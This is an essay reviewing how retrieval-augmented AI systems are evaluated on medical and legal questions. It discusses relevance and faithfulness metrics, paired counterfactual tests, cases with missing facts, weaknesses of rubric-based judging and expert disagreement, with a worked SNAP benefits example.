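A Yale-led evaluation by Kim and colleagues, released in November 2025, is among the most thorough of the usual kind. Eighteen experts made 80,502 judgements about answers that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both now old models, gave with and without retrieval. Half of the 200 questions came from real patients, and the other half were similar to questions in the American medical licensing exam.

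The experts judged relevance and completeness against "must-have" statements, the essential points of each reference answer. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passage among their sixteen. The models also chose poorly among the passages. GPT-4o cited 49% of the relevant passages and Llama cited 28%, and more than half of the retrieved passages each model cited were irrelevant.

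The table shows how the answers changed with retrieval, in percentage points.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no factual error | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Statements that were true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers containing every must-have point | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Must-have points covered | −0.4 | −5.4 |

The largest fall, from 68% to 62% of GPT-4o's answers, is a difference of twelve answers, so part of it may be chance. Experts who labelled the same statements agreed only moderately on which were true (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But the same expert judged all four answers to each question, which makes comparing them fairer.

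Kim and colleagues trained their filter for irrelevant passages on the experts' relevance labels, and they replaced each question with the model's first answer to it for a second search. Besides its 12-point gain on MedMCQA, a hard set of examination questions, Llama scored up to 8.2 points higher on MedXpertQA, another hard set, than it did without retrieval. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same sets and nothing on three easier ones. Each figure is the best of six settings for the number of passages, so a developer who has to pick one setting in advance should expect smaller gains.

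None of the labels measures applicability alone. For the question "Is poison ivy contagious between people?", the search found pages about a comic-book character called Poison Ivy. For "What is the safest amount of Advil to take at one time?", it found studies in which 400 mg of ibuprofen was the standard single adult dose. Those statements were true but came from a setting that did not match the question, and GPT-4o answered that 400 mg was the safest amount. If neither set of passages supports a must-have point, both are labeled "irrelevant".

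The factuality label has the same problem. Without retrieval, GPT-4o called a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL normal. With retrieval, it called the level abnormal because it took an upper limit of 25 from a passage that did not fit the question. If an expert marks this answer "false", the label doesn't show that the error came from using the wrong passage. The experts also judged each statement separately, so "the usual adult dose is 400 mg" could count as true even in an answer to someone who should not take the drug.

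Completeness comes closest to measuring whether an answer applies to the person asking. If the reference answer warns against ibuprofen in late pregnancy, an answer without the warning loses credit. But this works only if the writer of the reference answer thought of pregnancy. An answer can also get credit for including the warning while still recommending a dose of ibuprofen.

### A high faithfulness score with no documents

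*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five ways of searching on 250 biomedical questions. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged the answers. The average faithfulness score was between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieved passages, and 0.978 without any.

The scoring software, DeepEval, gives credit to any claim that the passages don't contradict, so when there are no passages, every claim gets credit. The prompt also told the model to reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" when the documents didn't contain enough evidence, so many of the answers written without passages were probably refusals that made few claims. A stricter score like the one in Ragas, which credits only claims that follow from the passages, would not reward factual claims made without any passages.

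The problem is visible in Bal and Puhan's other scores. The score for how directly the answers addressed the question fell from about 0.7 with retrieval to 0.287. An inapplicable answer is harder to notice because it can score high on both measures, as would an answer that gave the pregnant woman the adult dose of ibuprofen.

Faithfulness can conflict with safety. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) takes questions based on real trials and replaces the treatment with another term, sometimes a toxic substance. A model that follows the altered evidence is faithful to the text but may endorse a toxic substance.

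### Changing one fact

A paired test asks the same question about two people who differ in one fact that changes the right answer. A model that always gives the familiar warning will get half of the questions right, but it will never get both questions in a pair right.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, built from official lists of drug risks. One rule is to reduce the dose of immediate-release tramadol, a painkiller, in older adults whose creatinine clearance, a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, is below 30 mL/min. In one question, a 73-year-old man has a clearance of 52, and the model must choose which of several painkillers needs a lower dose because of his kidneys. The right answer is "None of the above". Lingshu-32B, a medical model, reached that answer partway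 through its reasoning, then chose tramadol because the drug can build up in people with weak kidneys.

Across 28 models, average accuracy was 63.6% on 284 ordinary questions and 45.1% on 183 questions that changed a patient fact. The models answered both questions correctly in 20.0% of the 89 linked pairs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 48.3%. The models were better at applying a warning when its condition held (57.7%) than at dropping it when the condition did not hold (37.1%). They mentioned the changed fact in 85.6% of the answers that wrongly kept a warning, so they had usually noticed it.

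The 20% score on pairs is less bad than it seems, because a model that gets 45% of single questions right would get about 20% of pairs right if its two answers were unrelated (0.45²). The tramadol question also leaves out the rule, so a model could fail because it uses the wrong cutoff rather than because it misapplies the right one. To test a RAG system, researchers should put the rule in the document collection and check whether the system both finds and applies it.

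Scores depend heavily on which fact about the person a question involves. Models averaged 84.5% on questions where the fact was pregnancy, but 30.0% where it was another medical condition. A test made up of pregnancy questions would therefore make models look much better than they are.

The changed fact must change the correct answer. In a valid example from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), where a model wrote the changes, a patient weighs 100 kg instead of 50 kg and the first dose of heparin doubles from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In an invalid one, the patient is a woman instead of a man and the answer stays the same. The second kind of change is still useful as a control, because a system that changes its answer after every edit is no better than one that never does.

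Experts can check the pairs. In *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), four physicians reviewed 1,500 of 5,383 pairs of diagnostic cases and accepted 96.1%. The researchers also use a "bias trap rate" to separate models that don't know the subject from models that ignore the changed fact. Among pairs whose first case the model got right, this is the share in which it repeats that diagnosis for the second. If a model gets the first case right in 80 of 100 pairs and repeats its diagnosis in 24 of those 80, the rate is 30%.

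### Removing the decisive fact

People often leave out the fact that matters, so a test should leave it out too. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) removed facts from cases based on medical scores such as CHADS₂. The missing facts could change the result in only some of the cases, and the models had to answer "met", "not met" or "unable to determine" for each one.

With the simplest prompt, GPT-5.2 was right in 93% of the complete cases and 85% of the incomplete cases that were already settled, but in only 11% of the unsettled ones. Prompting it to reason step by step and encouraging it to answer "unable to determine" when in doubt raised its accuracy on unsettled cases to 57%. The same change improved Llama 4 Maverick from 64% to 86% on unsettled cases but lowered it from 81% to 62% on settled ones. A test with only unsettled cases would have missed that drop, and a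 model that always answered "unable to determine" would have scored 100% on it.

Watanabe and colleagues examined 125 errors and found that in 102 of them the model had assumed a plausible value for a missing fact. A guess can be wrong in either direction, and one direction may be much more dangerous. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) therefore counts separately how often a method puts patients in a risk category that is too low and how often it puts them in one that is too high.

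### Fixing the date, place and source

A legal question has no right answer until someone specifies the date and the jurisdiction. De Martim argues that a benchmark should state these before any system runs, along with the period for which the provision is valid, the part of the law in question, the accepted authorities and the chain of acts that produced the current text. Otherwise the standard for a correct answer may shift towards whatever the first system retrieves.

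De Martim also points out that scores such as faithfulness compare the answer with the retrieved text, but a legal test must also compare the retrieved text with the law, because an answer can perfectly match a provision that has been repealed. The proposed benchmark has six kinds of task, including finding the version in force on a given date, recovering every higher clause that a fragment depends on, and linking each claim to the provision and the legal act that support it. One task covers provisions that courts have reinterpreted without a change in wording, which a test of text versions alone would miss. The benchmark is still a proposal and has no results yet.

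### A worked example

The SNAP exemption for parents lends itself to such a test, because the 2025 law exempts a parent living with a child under 14, while the older rules also exempted the parent of a 15-year-old. The researchers could fix the following in advance:

- **Date and place:** 1 June 2026, in a state that enforces the 2025 rules and has no waiver. The system receives both facts.
- **Accepted source:** USDA guidance on the 2025 law.
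- **Version A:** "I'm 40, out of work but able to work. I live with my only child, who is 10, and no other exemption covers me. Does SNAP's three-month limit apply to me?" The right answer is no.
- **Version B:** The same question, but the child is 15. The right answer is yes.
- **Version C:** The same question without the child's age. The system should ask for the age or explain that the limit applies only if the child is 14 or older.

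The pair earns one point if A and B are both right and otherwise none. Version C earns a separate point.

| What the system does | A | B | C | Pair score | Missing-fact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says the parent is exempt | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Always says the limit applies | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Always asks for the child's age | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | 1 |
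| Applies the rule but guesses a missing age | Right | Right | Wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Applies the rule and asks when the age is missing | Right | Right | Right | 1 | 1 |

The researchers should also record which document the system used, as Cymbler and colleagues did with versions of French tax articles. A system that relies on a page from before the 2025 law will get version A right by luck. When a system fails version B, researchers can use the record to tell whether to fix the search, because it returned the old page, or the model's use of the condition, because it had the new one. A control version could make the parent 41 instead of 40, which should not change the answer. For questions with several missing facts, researchers could use MT-InfoSeek's measure of whether the model collected enough facts before answering.

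One pair proves little, since the rule it tests may have appeared often in the system's training data. A useful test needs many pairs, covering different conditions and some obscure rules.

### What rubrics miss

A program can mark a yes-or-no answer, but longer answers need a judge. In medicine, the judge is often a language model with a rubric, a list of criteria that earn or lose points. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works by taking answers from OpenAI's o3, having another model add a single error to a copy of each, and scoring both versions with the same rubric. The table shows the results for HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by doctors.

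| Planted error | Original scored higher | Same score | Faulty copy scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A treatment unsafe for this patient | 56.7% | 38.7% | 4.6% |
| A finding stretched to a broader group | 20.3% | 69.7% | 9.9% |
| A wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% |
| A wrong threshold | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% |
| All thirteen types | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |

The first, second and fourth rows are the most relevant to applicability. Rubrics caught unsafe treatments more often than most other errors, though that row has only 44 pairs. They usually missed a stretched finding or a wrong threshold, which can make advice appear to cover people it doesn't. Ties were even more common on the other two tests, at 76.6% on LiveMedBench and 89.2% on HealthBench Professional, whose rubrics average about two criteria per question, compared with eleven for HealthBench.

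Some ties may be reasonable, because not every planted error matters. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 pairs, and in about 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed strongly that wrong doses and thresholds could do so, but the rubrics were especially poor at detecting those errors.

Farrow and colleagues then tried a program that splits an answer into claims and searches for evidence on each. In 380 pairs with tied scores, it caught about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been correct. This kind of check is unlikely to catch a claim that is true of other patients but not of the person asking, because the literature supports it.

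Rubrics worked best when a criterion named the specific fact changed by the error. Paired questions make such criteria easy to write, because the researcher knows which fact decides the case. For version B above, the criterion would be "states that the time limit applies because the child is 15".

### When experts disagree

Some questions have no agreed answer to check a response against. In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked five clinical experts to check health claims from Reddit. For each claim, the experts read the original post and ten abstracts of randomised trials. They judged whether each trial matched the claim's population, treatment and outcome, then whether the evidence supported the claim.

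The experts had several rounds of discussion to improve the instructions before the last round, which covered five claims. In that round, they agreed moderately on whether the population matched (a kappa of 0.416, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They agreed much less on whether a trial was relevant overall (0.155) and on the final verdict (0.124).

The verdict figure exaggerates the disagreement. Twenty of the 25 verdicts were "No Relevant Abstracts", and all five experts chose that label for three of the five claims. When 80% of labels are the same, two experts picking labels randomly at those rates would agree at least 64% of the time, so even frequent agreement produces a low kappa. The study is far too small to estimate how often experts disagree in general.

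Its account of why experts chose different labels is more useful. In one post, a person with epilepsy wondered whether grapefruit affects two seizure drugs, but no trial had tested this. Another post suggested pineapple juice for sinus trouble without saying how quickly it should work. If the writer meant within days, the claim is false, but one expert might consider this a small inaccuracy and another a dangerous one. The experts often accepted each other's explanations even when their labels differed.

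A serious objection to any test of applicability is that a trial often applies to a patient only to some degree. A benchmark that accepts only one label per case may therefore reward agreement with whoever chose the label. Even written rules can conflict, as American and British guidance on statins for people with diabetes does.

Some of the apparent disagreement disappears when the test includes more detail. For example, the statin question has a definite answer if the test specifies the country and the guideline. If a missing fact leaves the answer open, the right label is "undetermined". For the pineapple claim, a test could accept any answer in which the AI asks how soon the person expects relief.

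Experts will still disagree about some cases. Test writers can leave these out, as Hou and colleagues did when their reviewers could not resolve a disagreement, but the scores then cover only clear cases. They can also keep the cases, accept several answers and report how the experts divided. Joseph and colleagues favour showing a range of expert views over requiring a single answer.

A test can also use pairs of cases, because experts who disagree about a single case may still agree on how two cases compare. Two cardiologists might disagree about whether the RALES result applies to an 80-year-old woman with slightly weak kidneys, but they would probably agree that spironolactone suits her less if her potassium is 5.6 mEq/L than if it is 4.5. The test can check whether the system's advice becomes more cautious when the potassium rises, even if nobody can say exactly how cautious it should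 be.
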